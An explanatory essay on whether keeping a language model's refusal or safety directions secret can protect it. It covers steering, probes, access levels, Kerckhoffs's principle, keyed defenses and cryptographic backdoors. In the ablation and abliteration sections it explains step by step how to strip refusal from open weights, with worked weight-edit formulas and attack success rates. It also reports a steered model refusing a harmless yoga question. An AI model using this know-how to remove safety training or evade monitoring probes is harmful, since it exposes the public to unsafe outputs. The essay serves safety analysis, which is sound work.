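# Is secrecy a viable defense for safety directions in a language model's activations?

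## What is a safety direction, and what would be kept secret?

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, transforms those lists over many steps, and scores every token that could come next. Developers train such models to decline some requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer system. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this behavior in each of 13 open chat models to one direction in the space of those lists, which they call the refusal direction. More broadly, a safety direction is any direction that carries, induces or detects a safety-relevant behavior.

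If refusal depends on one direction in a model's activations, someone who knows that direction might be able to switch refusal off. An obvious defense is to keep the direction secret. Whether that could work depends on what the secret is, where it is, and what the attacker can do with it.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each token separately. The standard picture of how the layers connect comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each part of each layer then reads the vector,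 computes something from it, and adds the result back in:

x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The stream at any point is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. An activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

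Whatever a layer adds to the sum, such as a signal that marks a request as harmful, is available to every later layer until one cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior. The rotation would change the individual numbers but preserve angles and lengths, so researchers look for signals in directions rather than in single numbers.

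### Estimating a direction

The usual estimate is the difference in means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests produce (5, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 2), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1). The averages are (3, 2, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives r = (2, 2, 1). The length of r is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has the same direction as r and length 1.

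The dot product h·r̂ measures how much of that direction an activation contains. We compute it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. It is 6 and 2 for the harmful activations and 1 for both harmless ones. The harmful average is 4 and the harmless average is 1, and the gap of 3 equals the length of r.

Difference in means remains a common choice in 2026, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses it to compare refusal across training methods. It gives a different vector for each layer and token where one takes the averages. Activation vectors also tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so the paper divides each difference by the average activation length before comparing models.

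### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of r to an activation:

h' = h + c·r

Setting c = 1 turns the harmless activation (0, 1, 1) into (2, 3, 2), whose component along r̂ is 4, the same as the harmful average. A shift like this can make a real model refuse an innocent question. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the operation in the same form and summarizes the earlier findings as showing that positive values of c induce refusal and negative values suppress it.

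Ablation removes whatever component is there:

h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The harmful activation (5, 3, 2) has a component of 6 along r̂. Subtracting 6·r̂ = (4, 4, 2) leaves (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with r̂ is zero.

Steering with c = −2 happens to produce the same (1, −1, 0) from this activation as ablation does. But for the harmless activation (0, 1, 1), subtracting 2r gives (−4, −3, −1), whose component along r̂ is −5, while ablation gives (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), whose component is again zero. The results differ because steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes only the component each activation has along r̂. This matters for secrecy because steering requires knowing the direction, its sign and a sensible size for c. Ablation requires knowing only the line r̂ lies on, since using −r̂ gives the same result. Editing the weights can make ablation permanent, which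 people call abliteration.

An attacker's copy of a safety direction may not have to be exact. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). If a vector lies wholly along the true direction, ablating an estimate that has a cosine of 0.9 with that direction removes 0.9², or 81%, of the vector's component along it. The effect on the model's behavior need not match that figure closely. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. On one of their models, the typical cosine between two of these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to unrelated. Yet steering along any of them raised refusal in much the same way, and the differences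 showed up mainly in how the model refused.

So "the" refusal direction is a convenient shorthand. A harmful-minus-harmless contrast also may not isolate refusal, since harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in being refused. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) cites steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness and refusal operated independently. This makes it harder for an operator to define what to keep secret, because several vectors may serve the same purpose, and guarding one leaves the others unprotected.

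### A refusal direction that training left in the weights

Training adjusts billions of a model's weights, and one result is a direction that governs refusal. Nobody adds this direction as a separate object, and no file contains it. It appears when the model runs, and one has to estimate it from activations.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) states that the difference-in-means vector r is a mathematical function of the model's weights once the contrasting sets of prompts, the layer and the token position are fixed. Anyone with the weights therefore has, in principle, everything needed to compute r. If the weights are published, anyone can download them. The weights of a closed model are available to the developer's staff, the companies that host them, and anyone who steals a copy. The developer can keep its own estimate of r secret, but others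 with access to the weights could make their own.

### A steering vector that the operator adds

An operator can also add a vector while the model is running, without changing the weights. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defense like this against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will later retrieve. For each model, CounterSteer estimates a direction that separates cases where the model followed a planted instruction from cases where it did not. The serving software then subtracts a fixed multiple of this direction from the activation of every token returned by a tool, and rescales the result to the activation's original length. Because the software always applies this edit, the defense has no detector that an attacker could fool.

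In *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), IBM researchers describe an add-on for a widely used open-source serving program. Its configuration file specifies a steering method, a coefficient, a list of layers, and a path to the file that holds the vector. The vector and these settings are the secret, and they are stored with the weights on the operator's machines, where administrators can read them. Users see only the altered text, and someone who downloads the same public model elsewhere gets no trace of the vector.

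Of the three candidates, this one is the most like a secret key, at least in where it is kept. But if the operator computed the vector from public weights by a published recipe, an attacker can do the same and will probably get a similar vector. Russinovich does not rely on secrecy anyway, releasing the fitted directions with the software and assuming in the evaluation that the attacker knows them.

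### A direction that a monitoring probe reads

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations without changing them. A linear probe consists of a list of weights w, a constant b and a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which takes the dot product of w with each token's activation at one layer, averages over the tokens, adds b, squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if that number exceeds the threshold. In the three-number example, using r̂ as w and a raw cut-off of 1.5 would flag both harmful activations and neither harmless one. Probes are attractive because they add only a little arithmetic to what the model already does to answer. Google has put probes informed by this research into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

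The direction that detects a behavior may differ from the one that controls it. A probe is trained to find whatever best separates the two groups, and Russinovich prefers difference in means for steering because it is "the direction the data actually moves". Some directions tested for CounterSteer separated attacks cleanly but had no causal effect on the model's behavior. An attacker with a leaked probe may therefore learn how to avoid detection but little about how to switch refusal off.

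Sometimes the secret is more than one direction. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) takes in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at all layers joined end to end, so its w has far more entries than any single activation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. This probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a memory that carries over from token to token. It scores every token as the model runs, and in the paper's speed test it had an extra processor to itself. An attacker would need all those numbers to copy the probe, and would also need the threshold to know exactly when it raises an alarm.

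Like an operator's steering vector, a probe is stored outside the model's weights, and the operator can replace it without retraining anything. The operator's engineers can see the probe, but users see at most its effects, such as a blocked answer. Someone running a private copy of the model has no reason to run the probe, so it protects only the operator's service.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can find out, and do, depends on the access they start with. Four levels recur in the research on these attacks.

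| Access | What the attacker can observe | Can the attacker change activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Every weight and every activation | Yes, in their own copy |
| Text plus log-probabilities | Outputs, and numerical scores for possible next tokens | No |
| Text only | Outputs | No |
| Text plus a surrogate model | The target's outputs, and everything inside a different model | Only in the surrogate |

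Security researchers call access to the full weights white-box access and access to text alone black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts log-probabilities in a grey zone between the two, as a limited view of the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that these levels are strictly ordered, because a person with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and a person with the log-probabilities has everything that text-only access gives and more.

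Access to token probabilities deserves its own level because sampled text records only which token the model drew, not how likely each possible token was. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They added one vector to a fixed model, much as an operator adds a steering vector, and had a second copy of the model learn that vector from the first one's output. A few hundred examples were enough to recover the vector almost exactly when the learner saw full distributions, but tens of thousands were not enough when it saw only sampled text. This was a favorable case, since the learner had the base weights and the scores for every possible token. Real interfaces reveal less, and some give no scores at all. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message indicating that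 reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. A forum post is weak evidence of a company's policy, but it does show that an operator can withhold log-probabilities while still returning text.

A surrogate is a model that the attacker holds and studies in place of the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the general method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker develops an attack with full access to one model, then transfers it to another. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. An operator who adds a private steering vector to a public model is vulnerable, because the attacker can use the same model without the vector as a surrogate.

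Real services do not always fit the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. Configuration alone could also create a narrower form of access. In the software that Ko and colleagues describe, a single request can override the steering settings, so an operator who passed that option on to customers would let them steer a model without seeing its weights.

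### Learning a direction and changing activations along it

NIST classifies attackers separately by what they know and by what they can control. This distinction matters more than any other for safety directions, because learning a direction and changing activations along it are separate abilities. Both formulas above take r or r̂ as an input, and to apply either one, someone must also be able to replace h with h' in the running model.

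The strongest attacker in Russinovich's evaluation knows the safety direction but cannot change the live model's activations directly. This attacker receives the exact vector and its strength, and can practice on a private copy of the defended model for as long as they like. On the live system, they can only place text where an agent will retrieve it. A customer with the steering option just described could change activations directly but would not know which direction to use.

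Mishra and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they regard as realistic, almost surely no prompt puts a model into exactly the internal state that steering produces. A prompt may well reach similar behavior by another route, so the theorem does not show that a leaked direction is useless to someone who can only type. It does mean that success in steering a model through its activations is not, by itself, evidence that a user could do the same with a prompt. Someone who holds the weights can use the same access to measure r and to subtract it.

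## When does secrecy count as security, and can a direction serve as a key?

Nearly every secure system keeps something secret, even if only a password, so secrecy alone does not make a defense unsound. Cryptographers and security engineers have argued since the nineteenth century about which secrets a system can safely depend on. Most accept secret keys and distrust secret mechanisms. A safety direction is not clearly either, and it is an odd thing to keep secret if anyone with the weights can measure it.

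### The case against secret mechanisms

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that a whole army could use. The most famous is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and devices, not the key. Many people in an army have to hold the codebook, and any skirmish involving one of them might compromise the whole system. Kerckhoffs thought this was enough to condemn the codebook the French army was then using. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen General Suchet's cipher and used it to help recapture two towns.

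Another of the six requirements is that correspondents can remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget this requirement. Some officers argued that a weak cipher would do, since orders matter for only a few hours and the army could always change keys. Kerckhoffs replied that once the enemy has broken one message, they can instantly read every later message in the same key. He also cautioned against counting on timely key changes during a long campaign.

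Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the idea a mathematical form. It defines a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each possible key, each with a probability. It assumes that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities but not which key was chosen. Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and Shannon wrote that this uncertainty can count as part of the key, with its own probabilities. He also wrote that a designer should expect the enemy to find out the system eventually.

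On this definition, secrecy depends on there being other keys the sender could have used. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because a codebreaker can undo the transformation just as the recipient does. Even a large number of keys may not be enough. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, but Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to determine the message. This is because English has so much structure that almost all the keys produce nonsense.

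Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), applied the argument to computers as the principle of "open design". Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check that it is adequate. They added that it is unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, which applies fairly strongly to model weights that anyone can download. Harbeck and Young, writing about mainframes, quote similar advice from a NIST guide to server security, that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components".

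Secrecy can also hide mistakes from people who would correct them. Bellovin and Bush argue from the history of cryptography that open analysis finds weaknesses the original designers missed. According to Communications of the ACM, state examiner Douglas Jones reported poor key management in the products of Diebold, a voting-machine maker, in 1997 and again in 2001, but closed code and secret tests made it hard to tell whether anyone had fixed it. The same article says that publishing source code would not solve such problems by itself.

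### What obscurity can still do

Some people in security still see value in obscurity as an added defense. A footnote in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, reprinted in Levchenko's course material *Principles* (2017), describes a dissenting view common among people used to military security. They agree that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but would keep the design secret anyway because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, especially, more likely to be detected. Wilkins, in *Obscurity is the only security*, similarly argues for obscurity as a layer that slows attackers down or alerts someone to them. CERIAS, a security research center at Purdue University, says that obscurity works in many cases but that nobody should rely on it as the main protection.

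Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that openness favors neither attackers nor defenders under ideal conditions. In standard models of software reliability, hiding a program's internals makes flaws harder to find by the same factor for attackers and friendly testers, so the effects cancel. One side benefits only if something breaks this symmetry. The symmetry is doubtful for safety directions because an operator who has the weights can already measure the direction. Publishing it would therefore help defenders mainly through outside researchers who lack that access.

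In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model for when disclosure helps security, which compares how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Hiding something works best against a first attack, and less well as attackers make more attempts, learn from them and share what they learned. Someone with downloaded weights can fail a thousand times in private and then publish what worked. The operator of a closed service can log and limit attempts, so the case for secrecy is stronger there.

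I think these replies are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. They show that a secret may be worth keeping even when a system should not depend on it. So for safety directions, it matters whether secrecy is the main defense or an extra one.

### Four tests for a secret

A mechanism makes a poor secret because many people handle it, it is expensive to redesign, and someone studying its behavior can often work it out. The owner of a key can choose it at random from an enormous set, share it with very few people, and throw it away after a leak. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws the general lesson that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few of them and be able to replace them easily. These considerations suggest four tests:

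1. **Unpredictability.** Could an attacker who knows how the owner chose the secret guess it, or guess something close enough to work?
2. **Independence from public material.** Could an attacker compute it from things that are already public?
3. **Replaceability.** After a leak, can the owner cheaply switch to a new secret that makes the old one useless?
4. **Limited damage.** How much does an attacker gain from a single leak?

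A randomly chosen encryption key does well on all of these. It is practically impossible to guess, it can't be worked out from public documents, and a leak exposes only what that key protected.

A direction can look just as hard to guess. Activations in many models have about 4,000 numbers. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The chance that a random guess has a similarity of even 0.5 with the refusal direction, positive or negative, is less than one in 10²⁰⁰, so blind guessing will never find it.

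But an attacker with the weights can use the difference-in-means recipe, which leaves only the layer, token position and prompts to guess. Following Shannon, we can count those choices as the key. If there were 32 plausible layers, 5 positions and 10 prompt sets, there would be 1,600 candidates, fewer than the combinations of a four-digit PIN. These figures are illustrative, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because several candidates may work. The refusal direction therefore fails the independence test once the weights are public, and it is less unpredictable than it appears.

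A direction is also hard to replace. An operator would have to retrain the model to move it, and anyone with the new weights could measure it again. Copies already downloaded would keep the old direction. One leak would expose the direction for every request on every copy, much as one broken message in Kerckhoffs's army exposed all the others in the same key.

A steering vector or probe on the operator's server is easier to replace, although a new one computed from the same model and similar data may be close to the one that leaked. An operator could avoid this by drawing a vector at random, but there is no reason to expect a random vector to make a model refuse anything. The refusal direction is useful because the model already responds to it, and an attacker can use that response to find it. Someone would have to train a network to respond to a random direction before it could serve as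 a key.

### SpanKey: training a network to need a secret

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, does this for access control. The aim is a network that works properly for authorized users and badly for everyone else. The owner chooses a secret matrix B with m rows, each as long as an activation. For each use of the network, the owner draws m random coefficients α and combines the rows into a key:

k = αᵀB

The key then changes the activation, in one of two ways:

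h' = h + γk

h' = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k))

The first is the steering formula with a secret random vector, and γ sets its strength. The second, which Yan uses in most experiments, scales each entry of the activation separately. Valid keys all lie in the small subspace spanned by the rows of B. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI language model, has activations of 768 numbers. With m = 16, a random wrong key for this model has on average 98% of its squared length outside that subspace.

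When Yan trained networks only with valid keys, some of them learned to ignore the key and so accepted wrong ones, a failure Yan calls key absorption. On a standard image-recognition test, one network was right 90.4% of the time with a valid key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan then gave the network an extra "reject" answer and trained it to choose this when it received a wrong key. Accuracy was now 90.3% with a valid key and zero with a wrong one. In a control experiment with the same training but no secret subspace, the two accuracies were again nearly equal, at 89.5% and 89.4%, because the network needs some regular structure to learn which keys are valid.

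The method also worked on small language models. GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text was about 15 with a valid key and about 38,000 with a wrong one. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. So a secret set of directions can control a network's behavior, at least at this scale.

As a key, B passes the unpredictability test and is independent of public material when the owner draws it. It may not stay independent, since training shapes the weights around B. The attacks in the paper either assume that the attacker has B or bypass it, and none tries to estimate it from the weights. Yan warns that unlimited queries could let an attacker estimate the subspace, which is plausible but untested, and recommends limiting queries and changing the key regularly. Changing the key would take more work than changing a password, because the network has learned to accept one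 particular subspace and would need further training to accept another.

A leak of B is serious. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the first random combination of B's rows gave 99.2% accuracy, and searching for a better one gained almost nothing. The attacker may not even need B. By the scheme's definition, any single valid key keeps working, and an attacker with m independent keys could reconstruct the entire subspace with elementary algebra.

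A more basic problem arises if the weights leak, even if B stays secret. Without the key, the digit network rejected 99.2% of inputs. But a little further training on 50 labeled images, which required no information about B, brought its accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a new network trained on the same images. The key protected only the intended way of using the network, and someone with the weights could retrain it to work without the key. This was a small image network, and a large language model might be harder to restore.

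### KCR: hiding the order of the channels

Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, use secret keys for a different purpose. Their attacker tampers with a stored model, for example by flipping a few bits in its weights, in order to make it fail. Such attacks do the most damage when they hit the most sensitive channels (individual entries of the activations). One part of the defense, keyed channel reparameterization or KCR, shuffles and rescales the channels to make the sensitive ones harder to identify. For a layer with weight matrix W, it stores

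W̃ = P W Q⁻¹

where P and Q are secret combinations of reordering and rescaling. The next layer's transformation undoes this one's, so the network as a whole computes exactly the same function. The secrets stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that other software cannot read.

A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orders, more than 10⁸⁹. Duan and colleagues still "do not claim cryptographic secrecy", and they are right to be careful, because statistics that remain in the deployed network may let an attacker sort channels into rough groups, though not recover the exact order within each group. As with Shannon's substitution cipher, the system is less secure than the number of keys suggests when the data has recognizable structure.

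The experiments support this. They tested KCR together with error-correcting storage and randomized inference on six combinations of image network and dataset. An attack on groups of channels that took account of the defense succeeded 40% to 61% of the time, compared with 80% to 93% on unprotected networks. A stronger version, which combined partial information about the channels with knowledge of the other defenses, succeeded 49% to 70% of the time. Removing KCR from the full defense on one network raised the success rate of a simpler channel attack from 18% to 68%, so the shuffling contributes a good deal, but the attack is still feasible with more effort.

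Shuffling does not hide a safety direction. Suppose we shuffle the three-number example from the previous section by moving the last entry of every activation to the front. The activation (5, 3, 2) becomes (2, 5, 3), and r = (2, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 2). Someone who knows only the shuffled model can run the harmful and harmless prompts through it and get (1, 2, 2) directly. The dot product of the shuffled activation with the shuffled unit direction is still 6, and ablation works as before. The attacker does not need to know the original order of the channels. Schemes that plant decoys or aliases are different because they are designed to distort the measurement itself.

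KCR's permutations are easy to replace, since the owner can draw new ones and store a new version of the weights without retraining. But Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the original, unshuffled model. This assumption fails if the original weights are already public, and an attacker could then compare the two versions to look for matching channels.

### Where can a secret sit in a self-contained model?

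SpanKey and KCR both keep their secrets outside the weights. Could a developer put a key inside the model and then publish everything? *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) answers a version of this question for backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. In that setting, the attacker holds the secret, and a defender with white-box access tries to reconstruct the rule. With safety directions, the defender holds the secret and the attacker tries to recover it, but the question of what someone can extract from a published model is similar.

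Kaneko considers backdoors that an attacker installs by poisoning, where the secret rule affects training only through the labels on the training examples. The model must also be self-contained, so it cannot consult a remote server when it runs. Kaneko's "key localization" result is that the secret must then be in either the input or the weights. If it comes with the input, for example in a system prompt, the defender can read it there. Otherwise it is in the weights, and training can have put it there only through the labels.

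In the second case, the secret is learnable. Suppose the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from m labeled examples, producing a model that follows it on new inputs. A defender with m labeled examples of their own can run the same procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public, and get a model that follows the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

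Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret determined which lists were triggers. In the easy version, the secret was a single position in the list, and the rule checked whether the number there was large. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the secret was a random list of 16 multipliers. The models learned their training examples fairly well, but neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance on new examples.

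The easy version is very easy because it has only 16 possible secrets, but Kaneko found the same pattern with three backdoors from earlier research, which respond to sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in the words. Attackers averaged 79% to 90% accuracy on these, and defenders averaged 80% to 88%.

The result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers and non-triggers, and finding a rare trigger may be the hard part. When Kaneko's defender had to find likely triggers by searching the backdoored model, reconstruction took more examples as the rule became more complex, and it usually failed for the most complex rule. The result also doesn't cover secrets that enter by other routes, such as direct edits to the weights or the random numbers used in training. It concerns rules for classifying inputs, so it applies to a direction in activation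 space only by analogy.

Still, the analogy counts against secrecy. Developers usually teach refusal with examples of requests to decline and requests to answer. An outsider can write similar requests and see which ones the model declines, so they don't face the shortage of examples that might protect a rare trigger. The result does not cover a vector that an operator keeps on a private server, because the public model is then not self-contained.

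### Cryptographic backdoors

The other routes do allow strong secrets. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors whose secrecy depends on the same kind of assumption as modern encryption. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) describe the constructions and build one in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*.

One construction uses digital signatures and works for any type of model. The owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot produce them. The attacker adds a signature check to the model so that it misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find such an input or distinguish the model from a clean one. The private key stays secret because the model contains only the public key.

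Another construction hides a direction in weights that everyone can inspect. It applies to a simple kind of classifier that multiplies its input x by a matrix of random numbers, computes features from the result, and takes the sign of their weighted sum. For each row g of the matrix, with a random offset b, the feature is

cos(2π(g·x + b))

The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each row g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum of these features therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The rows are slightly structured along k, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can tell them from ordinary random rows, provided that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard.

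Collins and colleagues showed that this construction is practical by building it with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests detected no difference between clean and backdoored models, in either the weights or the outputs. These results cannot establish security against every possible test, so that still depends on the proof and its assumption.

A direction can serve as a cryptographic key, even in public weights. The attacker chooses k at random and hides it in the random numbers that training starts from, a method that Kaneko's result explicitly excludes. The classifier is unusually well suited to this because training never changes its random matrix. Training does change a language model's weights, and nobody chooses its refusal direction at random. Anyone can also write prompts that clearly reveal the refusal direction, whereas someone without k has no feasible way to produce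 inputs that reveal the classifier's hidden structure.

There is some evidence that cryptography could be built into language models too. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built a backdoor into a transformer by writing cryptographic operations into its weights, so that even someone with the weights could not find an input that triggers it. Using similar cryptography to protect a safety behavior would not stop someone from removing the behavior. Kaneko treats reconstructing a hidden rule and removing the behavior as separate problems, and mentions later work by Goldwasser and colleagues on removing backdoors without detecting them. An attacker who has the weights and wants the model to stop refusing only needs to solve the removal problem.

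## What can someone do who knows the direction?

An attacker who has the weights and a good estimate of the refusal direction can remove refusal with very little work, as Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024. Their experiments are still the starting point for research on the subject. Later studies have found complications, most of which make the exact direction less valuable as a secret.

### Removing the direction and adding it

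Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used 32 more of each to choose the best one. They then gave the model 100 new harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and harassment.

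Each answer received two scores. One was based on whether the answer contained stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and the other on whether a separate model judged it harmful. The two scores can differ. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one edited model gave a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, which was neither a refusal nor dangerous.

Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token, refusals dropped sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. They also tested the reverse on 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally followed. Adding the direction made the models refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

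The two tests are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because ablation shows that refusal depends on the direction and addition shows that the direction is enough to cause refusal. A direction that merely correlates with refusal should fail at least one test. Neither test shows what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues say it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

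They also compared the attack with other jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safety training) on 159 harmful requests. On three Qwen models, the attack raised the success rate from 7–10% to 78–84%. The results for Llama 2 depended on the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The attack succeeded 4–23% of the time with the default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, and 61–80% of the time without it. An attacker running their own copy can leave the prompt out. The same prompt barely protected the edited Qwen models, so its wording doesn't fully explain the lower success rate on Llama 2.

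The edited models kept most of their other abilities. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, and Llama 3 70B went from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen 7B dropped more on the same problems, from 48.1% to 41.8%. Every model also scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. Many of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, so a less cautious model might answer them differently. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version speculated about the government's motives.

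Subtracting the direction stopped refusals about as well as ablating it but did more harm to ordinary answers. Arditi and colleagues measured this harm with loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On Llama 3 70B's own answers to harmless instructions, loss rose from 0.116 to 0.126 with ablation and to 0.265 with subtraction. This fits the three-number example in the first section, where subtraction moved a harmless activation much further than ablation did.

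### Making the edit permanent

An attacker can edit the weights once and get the same result as ablating the direction with software that changes activations while the model runs.

Let x be the residual stream just before some part of the model adds to it. That part takes an input t, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, and adds the result:

x_new = x + Wt

Ablating r̂ from the new stream gives

x_new − r̂(r̂·x_new) = [x − r̂(r̂·x)] + [W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)]t

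Here r̂ᵀW is the list of dot products between r̂ and the columns of W. The first bracket on the right is the old stream with r̂ ablated. If the old stream already had no component along r̂, this bracket is just x, and the equation becomes

x_new − r̂(r̂·x_new) = x + W′t, where W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

If x has no component along r̂, ablating r̂ after the addition is the same as adding with an edited matrix. This condition holds throughout the model if the attacker edits everything that writes to the stream, because the starting vectors then have no component along r̂ and no layer adds one.

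For example, suppose r̂ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), as in the first section, W has columns (5, 3, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the input is t = (1, 3). The original matrix adds (5, 3, 2) + 3·(0, 1, 1) = (5, 6, 5) to the stream. This has a component of 9 along r̂, and ablating it leaves (−1, 0, 2). Removing the r̂ component from each column of W instead gives (1, −1, 0) and (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The edited matrix then adds (1, −1, 0) + 3·(−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is also (−1, 0, 2).

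This matters for secrecy because one person who learns the direction can remove refusal for everyone who downloads the edited model. It is an ordinary model file, the same size as the original, and runs in the same software, so its users don't need to know what a refusal direction is.

Releasing an abliterated copy of a model also makes the direction used to edit it effectively public. Every column of every edited matrix is perpendicular to r̂, so someone could find r̂ by looking for the direction that none of those matrices writes to. Comparing the edited weights with the originals would be even easier.

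### Reasoning models

The models in the 2024 experiments began answering immediately, so whether they refused or complied was determined at the start. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, and the outcome could be determined at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models of this kind.

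The researchers first checked whether the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than all the answers to the same prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the model refused. In one model, on the prompts where the chain made the most difference, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether it refused. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

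They then estimated two refusal directions for each model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the reasoning. Ablating either of them greatly reduced refusals on 487 new prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline:

| Model | Refusals before ablation | Prompt direction ablated | Reasoning direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
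| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

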